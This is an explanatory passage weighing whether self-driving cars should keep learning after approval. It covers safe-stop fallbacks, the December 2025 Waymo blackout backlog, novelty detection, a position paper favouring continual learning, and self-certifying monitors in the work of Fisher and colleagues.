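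A car on its first patch of ice faces the same problem. At 20 m/s, it covers the 60 metres to the queue in three seconds. It makes 30 decisions in that time, but the 30 observations all come from one skid. They might reflect ice, a burst tyre or a faulty wheel sensor, each of which calls for a different response.

In these NASA flights, engineers chose the damage in advance, tuned the controllers in simulation and could switch the damage off. The results support adaptation to kinds of failure that designers have considered, but are much weaker evidence for adaptation to unexpected ones.

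### Stopping when in doubt

The most cautious approach is to freeze the software and have the car come to a safe stop whenever it leaves the conditions it was approved for. This makes certification easier because a regulator can test the stopping manoeuvre and doesn't have to predict what the car might learn. For a single slow car beside an empty lay-by, stopping is hard to improve on.

A blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed the limits of this approach. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion. The mayor asked the company to get them off the streets, and Waymo suspended its service that evening. California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, said it was looking into the incident.

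Waymo explained a few days later that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. For example, ten workers who each took 30 seconds per request would answer 20 a minute. If 300 cars sent requests at about the same time, the last one would wait 15 minutes.

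Each request for confirmation was cautious by itself. Approval needs to consider what happens when every car in a fleet becomes cautious at the same moment, which no test of one car can show. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and would now adjust them to the size of its fleet. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures. Through a centrally released update, it began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A car that had instead learned that night to stop asking for confirmation might have cleared the junctions sooner, but it would have been experimenting among pedestrians on unlit streets.

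The strongest objection to stopping is that a stationary car can be a hazard. If a car stops in a motorway lane just past a bend, a driver arriving at 30 m/s may first see it from only 80 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², that driver hits it at about 18 m/s. On black ice, stopping in lane fails as a fallback. A fallback therefore needs its own operating conditions, as ASTM requires for drones, and somewhere suitable to stop. It also needs a limit on how many cars may use it in one area before the operator intervenes.

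### Adapting only what has been tested

A more flexible option is to test the fixed software over the whole range of a few quantities, such as its estimate of tyre grip, and then let the car adjust them. On the icy bend this would work better than using the verge. To stop within 60 metres when braking at 1 m/s², a car must arrive at no more than 11 m/s. If its grip estimate reflected the ice, the approved rule for choosing a speed would slow it down beforehand, and the policy wouldn't have to change.

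But a car learns how much grip it has mainly when its tyres begin to slip, so it may still take the first icy bend too fast. The first car to slip could warn those behind, which would then slow down using software that the regulator had already approved. A false warning would delay them, but a wrongly learned policy might do far more harm.

This approach covers only quantities that somebody thought to include. It can also require too many tests. Five quantities with ten settings each give 100,000 combinations. Running 15,000 collision-free trials of each, the number the illustrative change plan required for short gaps, would take 1.5 billion trials. Testing each quantity separately is not enough, because they can interact. On the F-15, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that one pitch weight contributed to the rolling oscillation in some flights, while in another a roll weight offset its effect,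 even though both weights were within their limits every time.

The F/A-18's wingtip encounter raises another difficulty, because an estimate can be within the tested range and still be wrong. Engineers would have to test the software with badly wrong estimates and limit how fast an estimate can change.

### Loosening the limit when something looks new

Novelty detection is a way to keep the deviation limit in ordinary traffic and relax it in an emergency. A detector scores how unusual the car's observations are compared with its training and test data. The limit might be 1.01 when the score is below some threshold and 900 when it is above, which would let the car drive onto the verge.

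Detectors miss cases, though. Black ice, for example, looks like ordinary road. The F-15's threshold was a crude novelty detector, and it filtered out the oscillation that the network needed to correct. Lowering the threshold would have made the network react to trivial errors, and a car's detector involves the same trade-off.

False alarms would be common. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm once in every 10,000 decisions and catches 95% of truly new situations, which occur once in 100 million decisions. At ten decisions a second, the car would have a false alarm about every 17 minutes, and over 10,000 false alarms for each real detection. If each false alarm raised the cap to 900 for a single decision, just one could increase a trip's multiplicative bound 900-fold, raising a failure bound of 3 in a million to 0.27%.

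Even a correct alarm indicates only that the car's experience is unreliable in the current situation, and it doesn't supply a better policy. Relaxing the limit at that moment gives the learner the most freedom when it has the least evidence. It seems wiser for the alarm to select an emergency manoeuvre that engineers have already tested on a skid pan and included in the approved policy. The car could then steer onto the verge on ice without deviating from that policy. Somebody would still have to foresee ice, or at least sudden loss of grip, but foreseeing loss of grip is much easier than foreseeing every cause of it.

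### The argument for never ceasing to learn

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that any deployed agent should keep learning if it cannot reach the best possible policy and still receives a trustworthy reward signal. They reject the assumption that a frozen policy is the safe choice. The agent's own actions change the world around it, as do outside causes such as wear and seasons. People also come to want different things from the agent, and new situations arise. A frozen policy then either deteriorates or needs people to step in, and both carry risks.

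They illustrate this with a simulated pendulum that an agent must swing upright and balance. In one version, rust gradually stiffens the joint. They saved the learner's policy every 30,000 steps and ran each copy without further learning. On the ordinary pendulum, the frozen copies eventually did as well as the learner. On the rusting one, the learner stayed close to its best performance, but the frozen copies got worse because they had never learned to apply the larger forces a stiff joint needs. The same pattern appeared over 30 runs.

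The paper also describes commercial successes. Cursor, a programming tool, updates its code-suggestion policy every 1.5 to 2 hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Lyft's online learning system for matching drivers with passengers added over $30 million a year in revenue. Lyft first ran extensive experiments that alternated between the old and new policies.

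The argument is persuasive for gradual change, such as brake wear and the concept drift that the UN working group lists as a risk. Anyone who defends freezing the policy has to account for the harm such change can cause.

This argument is much less persuasive for cars that learn individually on the road. A bad code suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time, and the pendulum can fall over without hurting anyone. A car gets prompt feedback about journey time but almost none about its risk of a fatal crash, so the reward is hardest to trust on the outcome that matters most. Rust also builds up over many thousands of steps, while a car on ice has three seconds to respond.

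Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and fallback policies to make learning safer. They accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, but object that people usually decide when it happens. For a car, that human decision gives a regulator a version to examine. Their advice to treat saved models as evolving rather than as numbered versions would conflict directly with UN Regulation No. 156.

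They note that one could say an agent has stopped learning if it stays within a small distance of one policy. By that definition, a car under a tight deviation limit is not a continual learner. Central releases would handle most gradual change if they came often enough. The remaining disagreement is largely about changes too fast for a release, and a single car has too little data to learn safely from those.

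### Could a car certify itself again?

If its approval no longer fits the situation, the car might in principle produce a new one. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, uses "self-certifying" in a narrower sense, for a system that checks whether it is still within the bounds of its original certification and takes action if it isn't. They do not expect the system to recertify itself.

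Their design has a central decision-making program that consults four models:

- a safety model, which describes the certified limits and the assumptions behind them
- a self model, which describes how each component should work and its current condition
- a task model, which lists the system's goals
- an interaction model, which sets out what it must tell people and when.

Separate monitors check for violations. In one example, a drone must report its status every second, but its antenna fails. The self model records the fault, and a monitor infers that the drone can no longer send its reports. The decision-making program then looks for another way to meet the requirement, and lands the drone if there is none. Fisher and colleagues planned to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from a long safety case would be very difficult.

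On the icy bend, the safety model could include the assumption that the car can brake at 4 m/s² or more. A monitor would compare the requested braking with the actual braking. If it detected the shortfall within half a second and the car could move onto the gravel at once, the car would have just enough room to stop. If detection took a full second, the car would still hit the queue at about 6 m/s. Such a monitor is feasible and worth having, but it can only trigger a manoeuvre that engineers prepared earlier.

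Full recertification would require much more. The car would need an accurate model of the new conditions, a candidate policy, and enough trials to bound the policy's failure rate. A simulator could run the trials quickly, but the car's assumptions about the road have just proved wrong, so the results might not be reliable. The car would also need an evaluator whose errors were independent of its own. Fisher and colleagues define certification as a decision by an independent body, so under their definition a car could not certify its own new policy.
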